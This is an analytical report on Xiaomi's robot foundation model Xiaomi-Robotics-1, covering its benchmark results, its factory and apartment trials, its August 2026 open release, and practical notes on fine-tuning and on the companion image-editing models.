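Shu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom-0*, modified Xiaomi's model itself. Starting from the released weights, they trained the VLM so that its internal results agreed with those of a model specialised in spatial information. They also added a small network that refines these results before the DiT uses them. In their own evaluation, the modified model scored 62.32%, slightly above the leaderboard's 61.6%. Some of the improvement may have come from extra training alone, because they trained the model for 18,000 further steps and did not test the original design with the same extra training.

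Published RoboCasa365 scores are hard to compare because models differ in how much they were trained on the test tasks. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) reports 62.6% for a model that was first trained on 300 tasks and then fine-tuned on the 50 target tasks. The same comparison gives ABot-M0.5 a score of 54.2%, whereas Guo and colleagues list it at 40.4%. This 14-point difference for a single model is larger than Xiaomi's lead over the runner-up. The official leaderboard is more consistent, and its maintainer re-runs submissions. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) lists the results of one such re-run, with 30 trials per task.

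### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

RoboDojo includes 18 real-robot tasks on three kinds of two-armed robot. Chen and colleagues tested ten models on these tasks, with ten trials per task. π0.5 had the highest success rate, 12.8%, while people steering the same robots completed every task.

The simulated and real rankings were only partly alike. Among the same ten models, InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation but second on real robots, while StarVLA-α ranked fourth in simulation but eighth on real robots. The rank correlation across all ten is 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, but this figure is uncertain because there are so few models.

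Some of the mismatch is deliberate, because the real tasks differ from the simulated ones. But real robots also have delays, camera errors and slippery contacts that simulation reproduces imperfectly. Chen and colleagues saw some models make jerky or unsafe movements that would only have lowered a model's score in a simulator.

Simulated scores can come much closer to real ones when developers copy particular real tasks. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compares simulated and real scores for 22 combinations of robot and task, and most differ by no more than 5 points out of 100. One robot scored 30 for folding cloth in reality and 33 in simulation. The largest gaps were around 10 points, as in sorting fruit, where a robot scored 100 in reality and 90 in simulation. NVIDIA likewise reports that model rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with those on RoboArena, which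 uses real robots.

Given these results, it is reasonable to treat a large lead in simulation as some evidence of a better model, but not to convert a score into a real success rate. After training on 36 hours of demonstrations for four new tasks, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of real trials, but only 14% of simulated trials on RoboDojo, because the tasks and training data were so different. Guo and colleagues report no results for RoboDojo's real robots, on which the best model in July succeeded in one trial out of eight.

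## What Xiaomi's robots have done in its car factory and in homes

Xiaomi tests its robots in its car factory in Beijing and in an apartment building for its staff. In its announcements, Xiaomi has linked only the household work to Xiaomi-Robotics-1, though press reports often credit that model with the results from both places. The factory robots began with its predecessor, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and Xiaomi had not announced a switch by November 2026.

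### Loading nuts at the pace of the line

In March 2026, Xiaomi reported a three-hour test in which humanoid robots loaded self-tapping nuts for the cast floor of a car. The robot took each nut from an automatic feeder and put it on a positioning pin, and other machinery then fastened it, according to Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*. Some reports, such as Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026), mistakenly describe the robot as tightening the nuts.

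Even placing the nuts is difficult. Each nut has ridges on the inside, called splines, that must line up with the pin. Otherwise, the nut jams or sits loosely. The robot grips each nut at a slightly different angle, and the pin is magnetic and pulls on the nut as it comes close.

The robots had to load a nut on each side within 76 seconds. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, attributes this limit to the pace of the factory, which Xiaomi says can produce a car about every 76 seconds. The robots kept to this time and loaded both nuts correctly in 90.2% of attempts, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026).

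One attempt every 76 seconds comes to about 142 attempts in three hours, of which about 14 would have failed, or one every 13 minutes. The success rate for a single nut was probably higher, because an attempt counts as a success only if both sides are correct. If the two sides fail independently, each would succeed about 95% of the time.

Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told CNBC that two robots had completed about 90% of their assigned work and that the biggest challenge was keeping pace with the production line, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*.

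### The July results

On 14 July, Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, announced that the robots' success rate with the nuts had risen to 98%, according to 凤凰网科技's *雷军谈小米机器人汽车工厂“实习* (2026). The robots had also begun two new jobs, sorting soft side covers for the centre console and folding empty parts crates, and succeeded 90% of the time at each.

| Month (2026) | Work | Published length of run | Success rate |
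|---|---|---|---|
| March | Loading nuts on both sides | 3 hours | 90.2% |
| July | Loading nuts on both sides | Not given | 98% |
| July | Sorting console covers | 15 minutes of uncut video | 90% |
| July | Folding crates | Not given | 90% |
| November | Sorting console covers | 8 hours | Not given |

Lei said the hardest job for a factory robot is handling large, irregular, flexible parts steadily for long periods. The robot has to take a particular console cover out of a crate and slide it into the right compartment of a rack. The cover bends when the robot lifts it, so a fixed path that worked for the last cover may push the next one against the edge of its compartment.

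辛 (2026), in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”*, reports that when a cover sticks, the robot senses the resistance, changes its angle slightly and tries again. When it leans forward to reach a cover at the far side of the crate, it holds the edge of the crate with one hand for balance. The factory's computer system supplies the numbers of the cover and the compartment, so the robot doesn't need to read a paper list. In the crate-folding job, one robot puts a crate down in front of another, which folds it.

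### How close 98% is to human performance

The 98% is one percentage point below the "qualification rate" of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). 钟 (2026) also gives the human figure as 99% in *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」，柔性工件长时作业成功率逼近人工水平*.

As an illustration, suppose the nut station ran for a full eight-hour shift at the March pace:

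$$\frac{8 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}}{76\ \text{seconds}} \approx 379\ \text{cycles}$$

At a 98% success rate, the robot would fail about 8 times in the shift, compared with about 4 times at a person's 99% and 37 times at the robot's March rate of 90.2%. The robot has therefore improved since March by much more than it still needs to improve to match a person. Xiaomi has not published an eight-hour result for this station. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that the July report gave no cycle time, so the robots may have worked faster or slower than in March.

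The time needed to fix each failure matters as well as the number of failures. A worker who feels a nut jam can usually pull it off and put it on again before the car moves on. If the robot can't do this, someone has to come over and help, and eight such visits per shift might take up more of a worker's day than a reader would expect from the 98% figure.

Christa notes in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that Xiaomi did not report the number of cycles, what counted as an error, or whether the figure accounts for rework or human help. No outside party has checked the figure.

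If Xiaomi measured the 98% in another three-hour run, with 139 successes in 142 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to just over 99%. Telling 98% from 99% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,000 attempts, or about 21 hours at one every 76 seconds. The evidence for improvement since March is stronger. Even if each rate came from only 142 attempts, a rise from 90% to 98% would occur by luck only about 1% of the time.

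The two percentages also may not measure the same thing. A robot attempt counts as a success only if both nuts are right. If the human figure is for single nuts, there may be no gap, because 98% for pairs corresponds to about 99% for each nut. But the human figure may include nuts that a worker had to straighten first, or come from people working faster.

### Which software ran the factory robots

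According to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026), Lei said the robots in the March test used software built on Xiaomi-Robotics-0, combined with reinforcement learning and several kinds of sensing. ChinaEVHome and Xiaomi Tech describe the main additions.

One was touch sensing in the fingertips, which supplies data to TacRefineNet, a separate Xiaomi model that corrects the robot's grasp. A camera often can't show whether a nut is fully seated, because the fingers block the view or the light changes. Touch alone can also mislead, for instance when a finger accidentally brushes against something, so the system combines touch with camera images and joint positions.

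The second addition was reinforcement learning. A diagram of Xiaomi's method shows an "actor", which is the DiT, and a "critic". In methods of this kind, the critic estimates how good a movement is likely to be, and training shifts the actor towards movements with higher estimates. Training uses stored data first, then new attempts by the real robot. Xiaomi also uses the combined sensor data to score each attempt.

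Xiaomi also needed software to keep a humanoid upright while it works. One controller solves an optimisation problem in less than a millisecond, with strict priorities in the order of balance, safety, the task and everything else. When the robot reaches for a distant part, it can only use joint movements that don't upset its balance. Another controller learned to recover the robot's balance by training in simulation with billions of random disturbances.

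The 98% figure came from the same station four months later. 钟 attributes the gain to data from the production line and better motion control, but doesn't name a model. Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 two days after announcing the result, and the model's project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, doesn't mention the factory robots. In November, Xiaomi reported on its factory and apartment robots together. IT之家's *小米机器人“双线突破* (2026), which relays the company's statement, names Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as the basis of the apartment system but doesn't name a model for the factory. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) does the same.

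Xiaomi has therefore published no evidence that the near-human figure came from Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Engineers could have tried an early version in the factory before July, but nothing in the announcements supports this. The published design would also have needed large changes for the factory work. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has no input for touch, and its training includes no reinforcement learning. The handheld recordings show grippers with two parallel fingers, while the factory robot, according to 辛, adjusts the covers with a dexterous hand.

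Press coverage makes it easy to confuse the factory work with Xiaomi-Robotics-1. On 16 July, 辛 presented the factory results, the data-generating model Xiaomi-Robotics-U0 and the new "brain" as three steps in three days. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) lists the 100,000 hours of training data among its key points, although the story is about the factory. Christa treats the models as separate releases but concludes that both depend on data from Xiaomi's own production. That is doubtful for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, because the company collected its own robot data in homes, and the industrial sites where some of the handheld recordings were made may or may not include Xiaomi's factory.

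In October, Xiaomi presented a robotic hand developed as part of its factory project. The hand has 21 degrees of freedom, meaning it can move in 21 independent ways. According to 量子位's *人形机器人开始拼真活，光跑跳翻跟头的路子走不远了* (2026), Xiaomi based the design on the movements of assembly workers and collected data on 1,827 of the 2,579 standard work procedures in 16 typical sections of the assembly shop.

### The eight-hour shift

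In the November trial, two humanoids sorted console covers for eight hours. Xiaomi says they met the station's production needs for the whole day, according to IT之家. 凤凰网科技's *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业 具身基座模型启动试运营* (2026) describes them as a new generation of Xiaomi's robots, so better hardware may explain some of the progress since March.

量子位 gives the fullest account, though its tone is very enthusiastic. Automatic carts brought crates of covers, and the robots slid the covers into narrow slots in metal racks. When a cover jammed, the robot pulled it back slightly, turned its wrist and tried again. When a cover fell, a smaller wheeled robot came to deal with it. When one humanoid ran low on power, it went to a charger by itself and the other took over its work. According to a blog post that Maxam cites, the charging stops came at 3 hours 2 minutes and 6 hours 3 minutes. The machines therefore completed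 the eight hours as a team, and neither humanoid worked the whole shift without a break.

Safety staff stood by but did not have to step in, according to 量子位. Xiaomi's earlier results do not support a claim this strong about human involvement. eWEEK's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* notes that Xiaomi called the trials an "internship", which implies supervision, and that the company had not published how often operators step in. Parolari wrote in July that the robots still needed human intervention.

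The number of times a person has to help during a shift is arguably a better measure than the success rate of a single insertion. A robot that jams one cover in ten but frees it within seconds may be more useful than one that rarely jams but has to wait for help when it does. If nobody stepped in for eight hours, the robots corrected their own mistakes well enough for this job, at least on that day.

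The supporting evidence is limited, however. Xiaomi's video of the shift runs at 10 to 100 times normal speed. At 100 times, a person could help for half a minute and appear on screen for only 0.3 seconds. Maxam, citing the news site Electrek, also notes that Xiaomi gave neither the number of parts sorted nor a success rate. Without a part count, outsiders can't compare the robots' output with a human worker's or tell how much work "production needs for the whole day" involved.

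Lei wants large numbers of humanoids in Xiaomi's factories within five years. In March, Xiaomi's engineers wrote that wider use would require breakthroughs in pace, pass rate, whole-body coordination and the efficiency of the robot's hands. The eight-hour run is encouraging on endurance but provides little information about pace or pass rate.

### Figure's robots at BMW

About two weeks before Xiaomi's July announcement, the American company Figure tested its Figure 03 humanoid on similar work, sorting parts in a BMW factory. 辛 concludes that Xiaomi is the only other company to have done work of this difficulty in a real factory, and that Xiaomi's robot was steadier for longer. The second claim rests on Xiaomi's 15-minute uncut video, and a longer video is poor evidence that a robot is more reliable. A fair comparison would need the same parts, the same time limit and a count of failures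 and interventions from both companies.

Xiaomi has one clear advantage in that it owns the factory. 量子位 argues that BMW can lend Figure a workstation but is unlikely to open its production data to an outside company. Xiaomi connected its robots to the systems that schedule production and direct the carts, so when the robots have filled a batch, the full cart leaves and an empty one arrives without anyone pressing a button. But Xiaomi is also its own customer, and an outside carmaker paying for each robot would have more reason to reject a disappointing one. An outside carmaker's decision to buy more would therefore be better evidence of the robots' value than Xiaomi's own announcements.

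### Packing luggage on video

Xiaomi attributes its household demonstrations to Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The project page ends with an uncut video of a robot packing luggage. Xiaomi doesn't give a success rate with the video or say whether the model was trained further for this task.

An uncut video is better evidence than an edited one, because an editor can remove a dropped shirt or join the best parts of several attempts. An uncut video shows that the robot completed the whole sequence at least once, which matters for a model that predicts only a short stretch of movement at a time.

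But the video gives no information about how often the robot succeeds, because a company can choose which attempt to publish. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ each time, the chance of getting at least one good recording in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a robot succeeds only 10% of the time, a team that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success. Xiaomi may have needed just one attempt, but viewers can't tell. The out-of-the-box and fine-tuning tests are better guides to the model's reliability because they count failures. Viewers also can't rule out off-camera help, such as an operator steering the robot remotely.

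### Fifty chores in a staff apartment building

The apartment trial, which Xiaomi announced on 3 November, was more ambitious. The robot worked in the shared rooms on the second floor of the Xiaomi Youth Apartments. In a continuous 32-minute recording, it moved on a wheeled base between a media room, a games room and a library and completed more than 50 small chores, according to 量子位. That averages about one chore every 38 seconds, including travel time.

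The robot entered the media room, put its storage basket on the sofa, and looked over the table and floor. It held a dustpan against the edge of the table with its left arm, swept the crumbs into it with a small broom in its right, and emptied the dustpan into a bin under the table. Then it straightened the cushions and sorted the things on the table, including a tissue box, a microphone, cups, magazines and model cars. It put some in the basket and others back in their places.

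Xiaomi built an agent system around Xiaomi-Robotics-1 because the model doesn't plan half an hour of work by itself and has no memory of what it did in the last room. This software decides which job comes next and checks the results. The robot surveys the room, then the system works out which area is untidiest and whether to start by sweeping or collecting objects. Before leaving, the robot turns around in the middle of the room to check for anything it missed.

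Such checks can make a large difference over a long series of chores. If a robot completed each of 50 chores 90% of the time and never went back, it would complete all of them in only about 0.5% of runs:

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

If the system noticed every failure and the robot got one more try, each chore would succeed 99% of the time, because it would fail only if both tries failed. The chance of completing all 50 chores would rise to about 61%. These success rates are invented, and some real failures, such as a broken cup, can't be undone. The calculation still shows why a good robot model is not enough for long jobs. Shen and colleagues found a similar benefit when a language model supervised Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in simulated kitchens.

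Xiaomi also gave the model extra training for the apartments. The team identified more than 20 skills that the apartments required and trained the model to recognise over 1,000 everyday objects. It collected several hundred hours of data on site, including recordings of operators steering the robot remotely, people deliberately pushing or disturbing it, and operators taking over after it went wrong. Takeovers are especially useful because they show the model how to recover from its own mistakes. The engineers also filtered the predicted movements to stop the arms from trembling.

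If "several hundred hours" means 300, the team collected up to about 15 hours for each skill. That is in the same range as the fine-tuning tests, which used an average of 9 or 36 hours per task. The trial fits Xiaomi's claim that its model adapts to new work with a moderate amount of data. It doesn't support the claim that the model works out of the box, because the robot had trained in the building where it was working. According to IT之家, the team improved the pre-trained model over several rounds of post-training, so the apartment robot probably doesn't run the version that Xiaomi tested in July.

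The 32-minute recording has the same weakness as the luggage video, because Xiaomi has not said how many other runs there were or how many chores failed. 量子位 describes missed grasps, collisions and human takeovers during the trial as a source of further training data, so people evidently still have to help at times. 量子位 also expects the robot to repeat the whole series of chores "seamlessly" in real homes, which the trial did not test. A private home would have different furniture and less space, and the system would not have several hundred hours of recordings made there. Xiaomi could test this by running the same system in several homes where it has collected no data and counting the completed chores and human takeovers in every run.

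## What was released in August 2026 and what others can do with it

On 5 August 2026, Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share code and models. People outside the company can now run and retrain it on their own machines. According to 凤凰网's *小米具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1正式开源，基于超10万小时训练数据* (2026), the release covers the whole process from post-training on robot data to running the model on a robot, and includes code for the benchmark tests.

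### What Xiaomi published

| Part of the system | In the announced release |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes |
| Code for post-training on robot data | Yes |
| Code for running the model on a robot | Yes |
| Code for the benchmark tests | Yes |
| Code for pre-training | No |
| Software for labelling the recordings | No |
| 100,000 hours of handheld recordings | No |
| More than 7,200 hours of Xiaomi's robot recordings | No |

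The release starts at post-training and leaves out pre-training, the stage that distinguishes this model from most others. In July, Xiaomi promised to open the code and weights "fully", 每日经济新闻 reported. It did not promise to release the recordings, but a reader could reasonably have expected the pre-training code.

Neither 凤凰网 nor TechNode says which sizes of the model Xiaomi released, or which stage of training the weights come from. A laboratory with thousands of hours of robot recordings would probably prefer weights from the end of pre-training, so it could do its own post-training. A laboratory with only a few hours of recordings would be better off with the post-trained weights. Anyone checking a benchmark score needs the weights that Xiaomi trained for that benchmark. For the earlier Xiaomi-Robotics-0, Xiaomi had published one pre-trained version and five benchmark versions by May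 2026.

The two outlets don't mention a licence either. Goodtech's *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* reports that Xiaomi released a later model, U1, under Apache 2.0, which lets companies modify the model and sell what they build with it. A company that wants to use Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in a product should check its licence file rather than assume the same terms.

### Using the model on another robot arm

A laboratory with one arm bolted to a table might want it to put a banana in a basket. In *Focus and Follow*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 demonstrations of this task on an AgileX PiPER, a six-joint arm, using two external cameras and one on the wrist. They trained π0.5 on the recordings, but this step would be much the same for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. If each demonstration takes 30 seconds, the full set comes to 50 minutes. Xiaomi's own low-data tests used about nine hours per task, so the laboratory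 might not reach the same success rate.

The laboratory then converts its recordings to Xiaomi's relative-pose format, masking out the second arm, base and waist that its robot lacks. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the software still runs. *XPolicyLab*, which describes shared software for connecting robot models to simulators and robots, lists camera names, the order of colour channels and the scale of the gripper values as common sources of error. If the laboratory's robot uses 1 for an open gripper and the model uses 1 for a closed one, the arm will reach the banana and open its fingers. If the software swaps red and blue, the yellow banana will look cyan to the model. The laboratory can easily check for errors in the poses and gripper values by converting a demonstration, converting it back and having the arm replay it.

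Memory is likely to be the main constraint on fine-tuning. The following estimates are based on the number of parameters in the main version and are not Xiaomi's figures. Each parameter takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format. Standard training with the Adam method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter it adjusts, because it also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages.

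| What the laboratory does | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | 5.1 billion × 2 bytes | 10 GB |
| Trains only the DiT | 4.5 billion × 2 bytes + 0.6 billion × 16 bytes | 19 GB |
| Trains the whole model | 5.1 billion × 16 bytes | 82 GB |

Intermediate results also take up memory, and the amount grows with the number of examples in a batch. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory, such as the RTX 4090, should be able to run the model, but training all of it requires several cards or one with far more memory.

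Training only the DiT saves memory but leaves the VLM unable to adapt to new camera views. *Agentic World Action Models* (2026) describes this approach for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, with the VLM frozen and the action network trained separately for each of eight real-world tasks. Training still used eight H100 data-centre processors and batches of 640 examples.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another way to save memory. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

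$$W' = W + BA$$

The VLM in Xiaomi's main version has a hidden size of 2,560. If $W$ has that many rows and columns, it has about 6.6 million values. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 16 × (2,560 + 2,560) = 81,920 values, or 1.25% as many. Guo, Shi and colleagues used this method at rank 16 to train π0.5 on five RTX 6000 cards. A laboratory could do the same with Xiaomi-Robotics-1, though it might have to write some of the code itself.

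The finished model can run on a separate computer from the robot's own. In XPolicyLab's design, a server with a graphics card runs the model, while the robot's controller sends it images and receives action chunks over a network. The controller sets how many steps of a chunk to carry out before it requests the next one. Network delay adds to the model's computing time. In Xiaomi-Robotics-0, Xiaomi's method for keeping the robot moving covered a total delay of at most 200 milliseconds.

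*XPolicyLab* also reports how long six engineers took to connect π0.5 to the simulated RoboDojo benchmark in three ways. The median time was more than five hours starting from the model's original code, about two hours with XPolicyLab's standard format, and about 30 minutes when an AI coding agent did most of the work. Connecting a real arm would probably take longer, because someone also has to position the cameras and make sure the first movements don't damage anything.

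### Checking the benchmark scores

RoboCasa365 is a good place to start because its simulator and training data are public. Hugging Face's *RoboCasa365* lists 2,500 simulated kitchens and more than 600 hours of human demonstrations. Xiaomi reports a 57.4% success rate, and Shen and colleagues measured 57.5% on a smaller set of scenes.

Guo, Shi and colleagues provide a second check. After some ordinary fine-tuning, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 80.1% of trials on atomic tasks, 57.4% on composite tasks from the training data and 31.9% on unseen composite tasks. Xiaomi's figures are 80.2%, 57.1% and 32.1%. Weighted by the number of tasks, the new results give

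$$\frac{18 \times 80.1 + 16 \times 57.4 + 16 \times 31.9}{50} = 57.4$$

The agreement is good evidence that the published score is right, but weaker evidence about the training method. Guo, Shi and colleagues describe only a few fine-tuning steps, so they probably started from weights that Xiaomi had already trained for this benchmark. If so, they re-tested Xiaomi's weights but did not test whether repeating the training would produce equally good ones.

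For RoboDojo, Xiaomi's team contributed the software that connects its model to XPolicyLab. With a model that is already connected, installation and a single evaluation command take about ten minutes, not counting the download, but the full official protocol would take far longer.

The real-robot results are harder to check, because other laboratories don't have Xiaomi's robots or test rooms, and the announced release doesn't include the demonstrations of the four new tasks. Another laboratory could instead enter the model in RoboDojo's real-robot test. On 4 August, the day before the release, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was fourth on that test's leaderboard with a success rate of 3.9%. Almost certainly nobody had entered Xiaomi-Robotics-1 yet, because it wasn't among the top ten even though the tenth model had scored zero.

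### Repeating the training

Nobody outside Xiaomi can repeat the full training with what the company announced. A team would first need hundreds of people to make its own recordings. It could rebuild the labelling software from the technical report, but would have to guess the clip length and the training time.

A well-funded laboratory could run a smaller version of the experiment. In Xiaomi's tests, the first 2,500 hours of handheld recordings raised the success rate from 26% to 53%, the largest gain in the series. At the collection rate Ding Yan estimated, nine or ten people could record that much in six months to a year. The laboratory would need a substitute for Xiaomi's robot recordings in post-training, so its success rates wouldn't match Xiaomi's exactly. It could still answer the more important question of whether handheld pre-training makes such a large difference on other robots.

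### How the release compares with others

Outsiders can do roughly the same things with Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as with Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Both models have public weights and code for further training, but neither team has released all of its training recordings. Physical Intelligence's newer models, which it offers through its online service, are less open.

Nvidia's GR00T models also have public weights and code, and *Agentic World Action Models* started from both. The RoboCasa team has published versions of GR00T N1.5 that it trained on RoboCasa365, its benchmark of simulated kitchens, so users can compare their own training runs with those weights.

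Xiaomi released the post-training code for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 twenty days after presenting the model. That was faster than for *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, whose full post-training code came out on 27 April 2026, more than ten weeks after the company presented that model.

### What other teams have done with it

By November 2026, Shu and colleagues had built Axiom-0 from the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 weights, Mao and colleagues had fine-tuned the model for a simulated AgiBot, and Shen and colleagues had used a language model to direct it. Judging by their tests, new users can expect the model to recover poorly from missed grasps and sometimes reach for the wrong object.

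Guo, Shi and colleagues tried to improve how the model uses its camera images. Robot models normally divide an image into equal patches, so a small object gets few patches and a bare wall may get many. Their method, FoFo, uses the attention from the previous prediction to find the parts of the image that mattered for the movement, and samples those parts more densely in the next image. The total number of patches stays the same. Along each side of the image, the share of patches that a region receives is

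$$p = 0.35\,u + 0.65\,a$$

where $u$ is the region's share of the length and $a$ is its share of the attention. If a banana takes up 10% of the width and gets 50% of the attention, it receives 0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 50% = 36% of the columns. The first term keeps some patches on the rest of the scene. When Guo, Shi and colleagues removed it in tests with π0.5, the success rate fell by 17.3 points.

On RoboCasa365, the method raised Xiaomi-Robotics-1's success rate from 57.4% to 59.9%. With 2,500 trials for each version, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The gain was 3.9 points on atomic tasks but only 1.0 on unseen composite tasks. A sharper view helps the robot turn a knob, but evidently does little to help it choose which knob to turn or what to do next.

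The same method raised π0.5's score from 16.9% to 32.5%. Guo, Shi and colleagues used π0.5 for their tests on the real arm, where average success over four tasks rose from 61% to 80%. It is unknown whether Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would benefit as much on a real robot.

Other researchers have cited the technical report, including in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), *UniWAM* (2026) and *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), but the citations don't show that these teams ran the model. Few people seem to download models of this kind. At the start of May 2026, Hugging Face showed 1,403 downloads across the six versions of Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and two versions accounted for 1,215 of them.

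### The companion models U0 and U1

Xiaomi has also released two models that produce training images for robots but don't control robots themselves. A developer with a recording of a robot putting shoes away can use one of these models to change the floor, the lighting or the furniture, and then train a robot model on the new images paired with the original movements.

This only works if the edits leave the important objects where they were. If a shoe shifts three centimetres in the picture while the recorded path stays the same, the robot model learns to close the gripper beside the shoe. The edits also have to match across cameras, because a shoe that is brown in the head camera and black in the wrist camera would be a confusing example.

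According to its model page (Xiaomi, 2026), Xiaomi-Robotics-U0 has 34 billion parameters, which take up 68 GB at 2 bytes each. Xiaomi released the weights and the code for generating images in July. In September it added a version with 4 billion parameters, whose weights need about 8 GB. Xiaomi lists the training code among the page's news items, but further down the page it promises the code for a future release.

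*Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* reports that human judges preferred the model's robot scenes to those of GPT-Image-2.0. The paper's robot test is more informative, because a convincing picture isn't necessarily good training data. Training with images from U0 raised the success rate of π0.5, a competitor's model, from 36.9% to 63.2% on real manipulation tasks under conditions that differed from the training data. Xiaomi did not measure this gain with Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

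U1, which Xiaomi released in December, also has 34 billion parameters and edits the views of three robot cameras together. Goodtech reports that U1 raised the success rate in unfamiliar surroundings from 11.1% to 82.2%. Nothing connects this figure to Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and the 71-point increase depends heavily on how low the rate was to begin with. For example, a robot model trained on demonstrations from a single room would gain a lot from pictures of other rooms.

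Xiaomi-Robotics-1 may benefit less from edited images, because its handheld recordings already come from a wide range of real places. Edited images also can't add new movements, such as a different grip for a heavier shoe. Xiaomi could measure the benefit by fine-tuning the model on the same 36 hours of demonstrations with and without edited copies, then testing both versions in unfamiliar rooms.
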